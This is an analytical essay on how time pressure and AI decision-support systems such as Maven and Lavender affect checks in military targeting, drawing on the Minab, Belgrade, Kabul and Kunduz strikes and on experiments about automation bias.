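US forces prepared their attacks with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was part of the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether the school was among them.

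Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. The outlet says the military's AI currently helps mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and the Guard Corps compound was a fixed site the military already knew about. Bloomberg's sources, however, listed overreliance on AI among the causes.

These accounts are compatible. The false entry was years old, so the error did not have to originate in the software, and Lawfare also says that poor data probably led to the strike. But people can rely too much on software even when it only passes on an old entry. If Maven assembled in moments a file that used to take an analyst hours, it may have removed the time in which somebody would have looked at the building. Judging this would require knowing what Maven displayed about the site and what the reviewers did with that information.

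#### The unreleased investigation

The Pentagon's own report could answer that, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In June, Bloomberg's sources said that investigators had finished in April. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November elections.

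Reports also differ on how thorough the investigation was. CNN reported in July that Central Command had prevented others from looking into the strike. Crust News takes CNN's report to mean that nobody ordered the standard intelligence review, while The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the review as delayed. The leaks should not count as the findings of a published investigation. The leaks agree fairly well on the outdated record, which fits the satellite pictures, but there is much less public evidence for the claims about ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

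The outdated record does not excuse the attack. Sarah Yager, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, argues in *Iran* (2026) that the reported findings show a violation of the laws of war, not "a blameless mistake". The staff had years to update the record of a fixed site, so doing so was probably feasible.

#### The strikes that followed

Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, reconstructed the timing of the attack. The first nine strikes on the area began at about 11:22 and lasted a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit. At 13:47, Iranian news outlets began reporting a strike on a girls' school. More missiles hit the area at about 14:30.

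The missiles arrived too close together for anyone to have realistically saved the school after the first explosions. The later strikes allowed more time. Forty-three minutes is long enough for one analyst to see the news and ask for a pause, if the analyst knows whom to call and the missiles have not yet left or can still change course. Staffs use combat assessment, the last phase of the cycle, mainly to see whether they need to attack a target again, but it can also be the first time anyone looks closely at what the target was.

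### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The planners had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away.

The committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal reported the US government's explanation. In mid-April, an intelligence officer had the agency's street address but no map that showed its building. The officer estimated the location from addresses on nearby streets, using a method meant for navigation on land, and picked the Chinese embassy's building instead. Reviewers then checked the location against databases that should have shown any embassy there, but these still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address across the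 river.

The staff had about three weeks between this first estimate and the attack. During that time an intelligence officer came to doubt the location, as George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress in July 1999. The officer telephoned colleagues about it before the strike but did not know that the building was an embassy. The doubt never reached a senior official who could have stopped the bombing. China has not accepted that the attack was an accident.

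Nobody could have expected the aircrew to find the mistake. A crew that attacks coordinates at night can confirm that the bombs are going to those coordinates, but not that the right building is there. People who launch Tomahawks have the same problem, since they may be hundreds of kilometres from the target. Unless somebody arranges a separate view of the target, the second identification just before an attack is therefore much weaker for these weapons than for a drone crew who can see children in a playground.

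### Why more reviews did not help

Several people had a chance to stop each strike, but extra reviewers help little if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing that a building has the wrong label. If three reviewers start from different evidence, all three will miss the mistake less than 1% of the time. But if the second and third only look up the entry that misled the first, the chance of missing it stays near 20%. In Belgrade, the reviewers depended on databases with the same gap. In Minab, people apparently relied on the database entry when somebody should have identified the target again.

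The doubts also didn't reach the people who could act on them. The 2019 analyst recorded a correction, but the people planning the strike never saw it. The officer in the Belgrade case telephoned, but didn't reach anyone able to take the target off the list. A recorded doubt is much more useful if the software blocks the target until a named person has dealt with the doubt. Some doubts will be mistaken, and each block takes time to clear, but for a fixed building the delay is usually a day.

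A fresh look can be simple. A supervisor can give an analyst a recent picture without the database label and ask what the building is. At Minab, the analyst could have noticed the wall, the separate street entrances and the sports pitch. Another person could search local maps and listings. This might take an hour or two, which fits easily into a cycle of three or four days.

### When a planned strike becomes hurried

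Staff can easily spend an hour or two on one depot, but they would struggle to do the same for each of 1,000 targets. According to the Arms Control Association, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or roughly 340 a day. Each may formally have been a planned strike, but staff have to divide their time across the whole list, so a target may get only a few minutes of attention in a cycle that lasts for days.

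Long lists also contain more mistakes, even if the records are good. If one record in 200 is wrong, a list of 20 targets will probably contain no mistakes, while a list of 1,000 will contain about five. If the staff have time to recheck 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random, they will find half a mistake on average. They can find more by starting with the records that have gone longest without an update and with buildings at the edge of a military site, where part of a base can be walled off and used for something else. The school at Minab was in both groups.

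A commander who wants 1,000 targets on the first day can also start earlier, or hold back targets that nobody has looked at recently. Bloomberg's account suggests that in February 2026 the demand for targets grew late, after the government had cut some of the people who could have checked them.

Attacking everything at once makes military sense because the enemy will move whatever it can after the first explosion. That reasoning applies to missile launchers and aircraft, but much less to offices. Forensic Architecture judged that the compound beside the school was probably used for administration. If so, waiting until the second or third day to strike its buildings would have sacrificed very little and given someone time to check an image of the site.

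## Which checks remain when a target may be gone in minutes?

Fifteen minutes can be enough for some form of all six checks if the people who do them are already at their desks. Independent evidence, such as data from a second sensor or an outside agency's opinion, tends to be missing. But a short deadline does not explain every hurried mistake. US forces followed a car around Kabul for eight hours in 2021 before killing ten civilians, and in 2015 they watched a hospital in Kunduz for 68 minutes before destroying it.

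### The six steps

The United States and NATO use the same six steps for dynamic targeting (Pratzner, *The Current Targeting Process*, 2015). Suppose a drone crew notices a pickup truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher.

1. **Find.** The crew detect the truck. They are looking in that area because a commander has told them what to look for and where.
2. **Fix.** The crew and analysts positively identify the launcher and locate it accurately enough to aim at. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed, which gives them the time budget.
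3. **Track.** The crew keep the truck in view. If they lose it behind some buildings they have to repeat the fix, because the truck that comes out may be a different one.
4. **Target.** The staff validate the target, check the no-strike list, estimate the damage, review the law and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon and an aircraft, and get approval.
5. **Engage.** Somebody confirms again that the target is hostile and sends the order to the crew, who have to receive and understand it.
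6. **Assess.** Analysts look at what the weapon hit and whether to attack again.

Five of the six checks fall in the fourth step, which the U.S. Air Force says can be the longest because it has so many requirements. An armed drone shortens the process considerably because its crew may find and fix a target almost at once, and sometimes strike it without lengthy coordination. When the crew strikes without that coordination, fewer people outside the crew have looked at the evidence.

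Time-sensitive targets go through the same steps as other dynamic targets and differ only in priority. The U.S. Air Force notes that staffs also apply the label "time-sensitive" to important targets that are unlikely to move soon, such as an enemy headquarters, and warns that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike. The label may lead someone to skip a check they had plenty of time to do.

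### Does only the timing differ?

A U.S. Air Force publication says that dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in the timing of the steps, not their substance. The staff must answer the same questions in both, but their answers may be worse in dynamic targeting. The same publication says that compressing a decision adds risk because it leaves less time for detailed coordination.

It also says that staffs may give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and that the nearest aircraft may be carrying an unsuitable weapon. In a full damage estimate, analysts adjust the fuse, direction and weapon, among other things, to protect the neighbours. If a farmhouse stands beside the road, staff with two days to plan might find a bomb and an angle that would leave it standing, but staff with ten minutes may have to choose between endangering it and letting the truck go.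 The attacking crew may also face more danger, since there is less time to arrange jamming or other protection.

Pratzner, who commanded the US Air Force's targeting centre, describes equal pressure to speed targeting up and to slow it down. He recalls that targeting professionals always wanted more time in nine major planning efforts and dozens of smaller ones. The public cannot see how much checking the US services require when time is short, because the detailed procedures, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), are restricted.

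### How staffs recover time

The simplest method is to work in parallel. While the drone crew track the truck, one person can check the no-strike list and another can look for an aircraft. The U.S. Air Force prefers a single team for this, since separate teams may fail to share what they know. But everybody starts from a provisional identification. If the crew realise after eight minutes that they have been describing the wrong truck, the damage estimate and the legal advice are wrong too, and somebody has to notice and redo them.

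Delegation saves the time needed to find a senior commander. The joint commander can pass engagement authority to the air commander, who can pass it to the chief of the operations floor. The U.S. Air Force wants this authority held by whichever command post has the best information and can talk directly to the crew. This makes sense when one post can see a launcher clearly, although that post may know little about a village behind the launcher.

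Commanders can also agree on criteria beforehand, such as which vehicles matter and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. The Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains US targeting staff, lists a decision matrix for time-sensitive targets among the products in its student guide. With such criteria, staff don't have to debate priorities while the target is moving. However, a strike can fit the wording of the criteria even though the commander would have refused it. For example, a rule that allows strikes on "launchers on open roads" could also cover a launcher with a family riding in the back.

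Lawyers save time by sitting in the operations centre. The U.S. Air Force wants them constantly available there and says they are usually available at lower headquarters too. A lawyer who already knows the rules of engagement and has watched the video needs no briefing. But this lawyer relies on the same video as everyone else in the room. If they have all mistaken a truck carrying drainpipes for a rocket launcher, the lawyer's advice that the force may lawfully attack a rocket launcher will be correct but won't prevent the mistaken strike.

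Aircraft can wait on call, on the ground or already flying with bombs on board. That saves the time needed to arm and launch them, but crews can use only the weapons they took off with and may know little about the area. If no aircraft is on call, the staff have to divert one from a planned target.

Keeping a sensor on the truck saves the staff from identifying it again, but it also ties up a drone that could have looked at the road ahead or viewed the truck from another angle.

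### A fifteen-minute example

This example uses assumed times to show how the checks might fit together. At 14:00 a drone crew sees a pickup with what look like rocket tubes in the back. It will reach a crowded town at 14:20. Passing the order and aiming take three minutes and the missile's flight takes two, so the latest time to decide is 14:15.

| Time | Work | What happens to the checks |
|---|---|---|
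| 14:00–14:02 | The crew report the truck | None is complete |
| 14:02–14:06 | The crew and one analyst study the video | Identification shortened to one sensor; outside vetting dropped |
| 14:04–14:06 | Another analyst compares the road with the no-strike list | Done |
| 14:06–14:10 | An analyst looks for a stretch of road away from houses | Damage estimate shortened; no comparison of other weapons |
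| 14:06–14:12 | The lawyer watches the video and reads the estimate | Legal advice shortened |
| 14:10–14:12 | The operations chief confirms that the target still matters and no friendly troops are near | Validation done |
| 14:12–14:15 | The commander asks questions and decides | Approval done |
| 14:15–14:20 | The crew look again, aim and fire | Second identification shortened |

At 14:12 the lawyer asks for five more minutes so that the drone can fly round and look at the open ends of the tubes, which could be drainpipes. The answer would come at 14:17, two minutes too late.

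The commander can decide on the evidence available, or wait and accept that the truck will reach the town. A third option is to have the attacking crew aim while the drone flies round. If only one minute then remains between the decision and the launch, the latest decision time moves to 14:17, which leaves exactly the five minutes the lawyer needs. The commander should tell the crew beforehand that silence at 14:17 means "do not fire". Otherwise, a crew that has already taken aim may treat a late answer as permission.

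Before refusing the five minutes, the commander should therefore ask which parts of the attack can go ahead while the check continues. If none can, the commander has to decide without the result of the check, but still needs enough evidence that the truck is a lawful target.

### Waiting for a better moment, and turning a missile away

The U.S. Air Force tells operations staff to decide the best time to strike a time-sensitive target, which may not be the first opportunity. If the pickup is passing a row of market stalls at 14:11 and will be among empty fields at 14:16, waiting five minutes may spare everyone at the stalls. The staff have to allow for aiming and the weapon's flight time so that it hits while the pickup is still among the fields. They can wait only if a drone can keep watching the pickup and its crew is unlikely to fire the rockets in the meantime.

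A crew can turn some missiles away after launch. Many of these steer towards a laser spot that an operator holds on the target. If a child walks into view, the operator can move the spot to an empty field, and the missile follows. The crew should choose that field before they fire, because there is no time to search for one afterwards.

A laser-guided missile can be diverted after launch for only part of its flight. Suppose the flight takes 30 seconds and the missile can no longer turn far enough in the last eight. If a child appears near the target, noticing the child and calling out take three seconds, and moving the laser takes two. The child therefore has to appear in the first 17 seconds for the missile to be diverted in time. Someone also has to be watching the area around the target, since the person holding the laser on it may not see anything else.

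### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the evacuation from Kabul, a US drone strike killed Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, along with two other men and seven children. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated more were imminent. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that a strike cell in Qatar mistook Ahmadi for a threat and followed his car through the city.

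Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and interviewed 22 people directly involved. His full report is classified, but a public summary, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), says the staff based their judgement mainly on intelligence and on the movements of the car and its occupants over eight hours. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, communication breakdowns, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He told reporters it was "an aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

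The last check for civilians failed too. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time.

According to the U.S. Air Force summary, the people carrying out the strike lacked the "considerable time" that the investigators had. This is fair for the last few minutes. The people near the car could change at every stop, and staff who think they are watching a bomber don't know when the bomb will go off, so they can't reliably work out how long they can wait before deciding.

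Time pressure is a much less convincing explanation for the mistake about who Ahmadi was, because the staff had eight hours to doubt their first answer. More watching doesn't necessarily correct such a mistake. If an attacker and an aid worker are equally likely to pick up a passenger or load something into the boot, ten such observations shouldn't change the odds, but they can look like ten pieces of evidence to somebody who already suspects the driver. The staff needed information that would distinguish an attacker from an aid worker, such as the name of Ahmadi's employer. It is unclear whether they could have found that out from Qatar during an evacuation.

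Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of the overall picture during a strike, and a review of how staff check for civilians beforehand. A force can prepare all of these before the next emergency. For instance, it could assign one person to argue that the driver is innocent and another to look only for bystanders. The second person would have had two minutes to spot the child and say "stop" before the launch.

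### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

In Kunduz, an Afghan city that the Taliban had captured a few days earlier, US special forces and Afghan troops were defending a police compound. At 02:08 an AC-130U gunship, an aircraft that circles its target and fires guns from its side, opened fire on a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF). The intended target was an Afghan government compound about 400 metres away, which Afghan troops planned to clear of Taliban. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counts at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

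#### The early take-off

The time pressure was real at first. The aircraft supporting the troops had used all its ammunition, so the gunship took off 69 minutes early. Its crew missed their briefing and had no charts showing protected places. At 18:47 an officer emailed them the hospital's location, but the email had not reached them when the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. Headquarters didn't confirm that the email had arrived, and nobody radioed the location to the crew.

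The hospital had been on the no-strike list for almost a year, and MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates again on 29 September. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that at least 35 people had received the coordinates by email before the strike.

The gunship was over Kunduz by about 22:20, nearly four hours before it fired. So the early take-off explains why the crew left without the list, but not why they still lacked it at 02:08. A crew that skips a check in an emergency could note it down and complete it as soon as things are quieter.

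#### Questions to people who could not see the building

A surface-to-air threat had forced the gunship into an orbit where its sensors were less accurate. When a controller on the ground passed the crew the coordinates of the Afghan objective, they saw only a field there. They searched nearby and settled on a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. They asked whether this was the right place, and about 15 seconds later the controller said yes.

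After the gunship moved directly overhead, the same coordinates led a sensor operator to the correct building. The operator wanted the crew to be completely sure before declaring anyone hostile. The navigator asked the controller for a better description but didn't say that the coordinates now pointed to a different building. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, then said the gate was on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on the north side, while the intended target's only vehicle gate was on the south.

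The crew kept asking questions, including whether to hit the T-shaped building, and the controller kept confirming. But neither he nor the ground force commander could see the target, and they hadn't told the crew this. They were relaying Afghan descriptions of one building to a crew that was looking at another. Asking "Can you see it?" would probably have exposed the mix-up in seconds. Reading out the hospital's coordinates, which the crew never gave to the ground force, might have done so too.

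#### The mistaken emergency

The commander later said he had heard gunfire and believed the Afghan convoy was pinned down near its objective, but it was about nine kilometres away when he ordered the strike, and nobody was shooting at it. One of the gunship's sensors had been following the convoy, so he could have asked the crew where it was. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan concluded that it was unreasonable for him to believe there was an emergency, and that the crew had seen no hostile act in 68 minutes of watching.

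The strike at Kunduz did not have the kind of deadline that a truck nearing a town creates. The troops were exhausted after days of fighting, which makes the mistake easier to understand. But the most valuable check would have been to ask the crew whether the emergency existed, and they could have answered almost immediately.

#### The calls to stop

The crew radioed the target's coordinates to their headquarters less than a minute before firing. Nobody there acknowledged the coordinates or plotted them on a map. If the crew had been required to wait until somebody read the coordinates back, the staff would have had a chance to recognise that the target was a hospital.

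MSF staff began telephoning several officials at 02:19 to say that the hospital was under attack. The special operations headquarters asked the gunship for its target's coordinates, and then whether its fire was affecting the hospital "to the south". The crew replied that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building. This was true, but neither the headquarters nor the crew realised that the T-shaped building was the hospital. An officer announced at 02:33 that the gunship was hitting the hospital, and the gunship fired its last round at 02:37.

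The gunship fired 211 rounds in about 30 minutes. At that average rate, it fired about 125 of them after the first call. Headquarters asked questions but never ordered the crew to pause while it waited for the answers. It could have ordered a pause without being certain that the attack was a mistake, and a pause would have done very little harm because the convoy was still kilometres away. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says that the steps several people took during this period were inadequate.

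The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They hadn't known the building was a hospital, so he did not call the strike a war crime. CENTCOM (2016) says aircraft now have the no-strike list on board before takeoff, so crews no longer have to rely on an email sent after launch. The list helps only if someone compares it with the building on the screen. The Kunduz crew could have radioed headquarters to ask for that comparison at any time in the 68 minutes before they fired.

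## Does faster AI analysis leave more time for checks or less?

Faster AI analysis can leave either more or less time for checks. In the example of the pickup truck, the damage estimate was ready at 14:10, the lawyer asked for a closer look at the tubes at 14:12, and the answer would have come two minutes after the deadline. If software had produced the estimate by 14:06, the lawyer might have asked at 14:08 and had an answer at 14:13, two minutes before the deadline. But the same software could have found six more trucks, leaving the lawyer with seven videos to watch in the same quarter of an hour.

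Supporters of decision-support systems argue that quicker searching and sorting gives people more time to think about each target. Critics reply that commanders will use the saved time to strike more targets, so each target will get less thought than before. The outcome depends largely on how many targets a staff takes on.

### The arithmetic of review

An unnamed European general would like to identify 3,000 targets a day, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. That rate is one target every 29 seconds, day and night. If a legal adviser spent 30 minutes on each, the reviews would take 1,500 hours a day, so the work would need 125 advisers, each working 12 hours without a break.

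Because 125 advisers can work at the same time, each review can take longer than 29 seconds. Anyone who has to see every target doesn't have that extra time. A commander who approved all 3,000 targets in a 12-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each, so the force would have to delegate. Tollast and colleagues expect most strike decisions in a large war to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. British ministers have grown used to following sensitive operations closely, but they could not do that with hundreds of strikes a day.

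The general wants to identify 3,000 targets but not necessarily strike them all, so a lawyer may never need to see most of them. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's headquarters for modernisation, describes a planned system that would reduce 10,000 potential targets to 1,000 priority ones. Half an hour of legal review for each of the 1,000 would take 42 advisers, a large number but not an absurd one. However, a ranking by military importance doesn't reflect how certain each identification is, so a building wrongly listed as a headquarters would come near the top.

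How much time a staff has for each target also depends on how much of its work the software can take over. Suppose a staff has 200 working hours a day and handles 100 targets. Each target gets two hours, of which 90 minutes go on collecting information and 30 on judging it. New software then cuts the collecting to five minutes. If *H* is the staff's total working time in minutes, *N* the number of targets and *c* the collecting time per target, the time left to judge each target is

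*H*/*N* − *c*

The staff have 12,000 minutes a day, and collecting information takes five minutes per target. At 100 targets a day, they can spend 115 minutes judging each one. At about 340, they have the original 30 minutes, and at 1,000 they have seven.

Even if collecting took no time, this staff could handle only 400 targets a day without cutting the 30 minutes. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, proposes increasing capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeting staff. It's hard to see how a force could do that and keep the same quality of judgement, unless people currently spend less than a tenth of their time on judgement or software can do some of the judging.

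### The pace of strikes with Maven

Before US forces used the Maven Smart System against Iran in 2026, a US Army corps used it with only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In the Iran war, Maven reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. US officials said the military also used it to help choose weapons, the Arms Control Association reports.

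Accounts differ on how many targets it suggested. The Decoder reports roughly 1,000 on the first day, while Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a *Washington Post* report that it suggested "hundreds", with coordinates and a ranking by importance.

The number of targets struck is better documented. US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes that as ten times what was possible before Maven. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer put the 38-day total at 13,000, according to the news site Breaking Defense.

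Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, calculates that Israel struck about 478 targets a day in Gaza during the first 23 days of bombing in 2023. US Army officers are preparing for more. In Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026), Colonel Jeffrey Pickler calls 1,500 targets a day "beyond the human scope" and says the answer is AI and automation.

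This table applies the same half-hour of legal review to each pace.

| Pace | Targets a day | One every | Advisers on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strikes on Iran, 38-day average | 342 | 4 min 13 s | 15 |
| Israeli strikes on Gaza, first 23 days | 478 | 3 min 1 s | 20 |
| US strikes on Iran, first day | 1,000 | 86 s | 42 |
| US Army planning figure for Europe | 1,500 | 58 s | 63 |
| European general's aim (identified, not struck) | 3,000 | 29 s | 125 |

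A large armed force can easily provide fifteen advisers, so the average pace in Iran did not by itself rule out a careful legal review. The first day's pace also does not mean that anyone spent only 86 seconds on a target. Tollast and colleagues say strikes on this scale were possible only because the attackers had collected data for decades, so staff may have reviewed many targets long before the war, although at Minab the problem was that the record was old.

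After the tenth day, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Park explains in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original target list was also probably running out, and new targets take time to identify and validate.

The effect on checks depends on whether the force is short of aircraft or targets. If there are only enough aircraft for 400 strikes, software that finds 800 targets doesn't increase the number of strikes that day, so analysts can use the time to recheck the best 400. If aircraft are ready but the target list is empty, every minute of review delays a strike, and analysts will probably feel pressure to approve whatever target comes next.

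None of this shows how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Maven's maker, Palantir, had declined to comment on how the system had performed in the war. Tollast and colleagues note that little detailed public data exists on whether the checks in recent campaigns of this kind were sufficient.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Operators of Israel's Lavender system reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing each proposed target, which is the best-known figure for review time. *+972 Magazine* published it in April 2024, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. At that pace, one operator could review 1,800 people in ten hours but would have no time to open a second source.

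The Israeli military disputed the report. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a system for predicting who was a terrorist, and that the military's rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also think that the account of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required in an identification. But reviews could still have been hurried, because a commander who accepts weaker matches gets a longer list, and each name gets less time unless more people review it. Records of when operators opened and closed each file would show how long reviews took, but the Israeli military has not published any.

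### Do people lean on the machine when they are hurried?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. If time pressure worsens this bias, a fast process gives reviewers less time and also makes them less critical of the machine's output. Two experiments varied how much time people had, but neither involved soldiers.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 316 members of the public had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. Some participants saw a timer that allowed about 60 seconds for each puzzle, and others saw none. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and a wrong or second-best one the rest of the time. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, people followed the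 poor advice 41% of the time without a timer and 59% of the time with one.

Another group had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. With a timer, they followed poor advice much less often, 44% of the time, and took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. Even though some of the advice was poor, people under time pressure scored 74% on average when the AI's recommendation came with the puzzle, compared with 51% when they worked alone.

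In an earlier experiment for the same paper, with 159 people, the timers went on and off every five minutes. Reliance did not clearly rise when they were on, apparently because people who had worked with a timer kept the same pace after it was turned off. If targeting staff behave the same way, they may not use their half-hour when headquarters gives it back after a month of rushing.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the participants' average reliance on the advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54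 with it.

Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 7% of the time, with or without the countdown. The average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points under the countdown, but there were only 19 such cases in each condition. Overall, the AI helped. The professionals were off by an average of 12.2 points with its advice and a countdown, compared with 13.6 when they worked alone without a countdown.

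Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less, perhaps because changing one's mind takes time. So the effect of time pressure may depend on whether it comes before or after the reviewer has formed an opinion.

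In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The cadets judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side by looking at the wings and tail, then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had been to university and had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

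Both figures seem to include trials in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. Cadets changed their answers about twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested.

Training may explain this encouraging result, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds, but the difficulty of the pictures changed along with the time limit, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

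More time does not make a check reliable if the reviewer has nothing further to look at. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images with marks identifying them as enemies or civilians, each mark visible for less than a second. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had unlimited time to decide which it had been, but they could not see the mark again. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The task was not a model of real military procedure, and the researchers did not vary the time to decide.

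None of these experiments gave soldiers different amounts of time for the same task. Time pressure probably makes reviewers rely somewhat more on advice they see before forming their own view. The size of this effect among trained targeting staff is unknown.

### Can software do the checking as well?

The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, among others, warn that decision-support systems can turn people from active decision-makers into passive recipients of a machine's output, who press "approve" without doing any of the work that would reveal a mistake. Kahn and colleagues, who summarise this argument, reply that the usual cause is human error, not the software, unless procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without thinking critically.

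That exception is important because a procedure can have the same effect implicitly. If a headquarters expects 200 approvals per shift, even a reviewer with excellent judgement and no automation bias will have under four minutes for each. The West Point results suggest that good training makes individuals more careful, but it doesn't give them more time for each approval.

Software can also run checks, which is a better reply to the critics. It can compare every target with the no-strike list, search recent maps for a school next door, and flag records that nobody has updated for years. Suppose again that a list of 1,000 targets contains five wrong records. If people spent half an hour reviewing each target, the whole list would take 500 hours. If software flags 80 records, including four of the five wrong ones, people can review those 80 in 40 hours.

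Under "automation by default, human by exception", a principle that Tollast and colleagues quote from the British defence ministry's targeting organisation, a wrong record can get through unseen because the software didn't flag it. The principle works only as well as the rules for what counts as an exception. If the checking software reads the same faulty database as the software that proposed the target, it will find nothing wrong. If it flags 600 records out of 1,000, people will soon click through the warnings. CNN's account of ignored warnings before the Minab strike, if correct, shows that even an accurate warning can fail to stop a strike.

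Developers can build tools for protecting civilians into targeting software, but Tollast and colleagues say it is unclear when or whether forces use them. Britain's Digital Targeting Web is a project to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons, and one of its principles is that legal and ethical safeguards "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues criticise this principle because, in their view, safeguards add steps and so can't speed up the targeting cycle.

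That is true of human judgement but not of all routine work, since a computer can search the no-strike list faster than a person can. A force that insists safeguards never slow it down may keep the automatic ones and drop those that depend on human judgement, such as the lawyer's question about drainpipes.

Some of the practitioners whom Tollast and colleagues interviewed doubted that such rigorous safeguards were needed. They argued that their enemies did not feel bound by the same rules, so slowing down was an unacceptable risk. This argument has some merit when an enemy battery is firing and more people die with each minute of delay. It is weaker as a reason to speed up the whole target list, since most targets on it are not about to fire at anyone. An enemy's disregard for the law also does not release a force from its own duty to verify targets.

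### Keeping the minutes for review

AI adds time for checks only if the force uses the minutes it saves for review rather than more strikes. In the example of the staff with 200 hours a day, the software saves 85 minutes per target. Somebody has to decide that the staff will stay below about 340 targets, or will hire more reviewers before going above that number. Without such a decision, the staff will tend to use the saved time for more strikes, because the daily figures show an extra strike but not an extra half-hour of thought. Planning slides for the Digital Targeting Web already include a goal in the form "XX targets in XX time".

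The simplest rule would limit the number of targets per reviewer. At 30 minutes each, a reviewer can finish 24 in a 12-hour shift, and the twenty-fifth waits for the next shift or for a colleague. The wait usually matters little for a fixed building. A fleeting target can't wait, so the headquarters would need to keep some reviewers free for urgent cases or let a named commander make an exception and record why. The force would also miss some targets that it could lawfully have struck, and a commander may reasonably raise the limit in a desperate battle.

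A limit on numbers only makes time for checking. The experiments suggest spending part of that time on a fresh look at an unlabelled picture before the software displays its answer. In the puzzle experiment, this kind of step took 14 seconds. For a building it might take five minutes, which a reviewer has time for in half an hour but not in 20 seconds.

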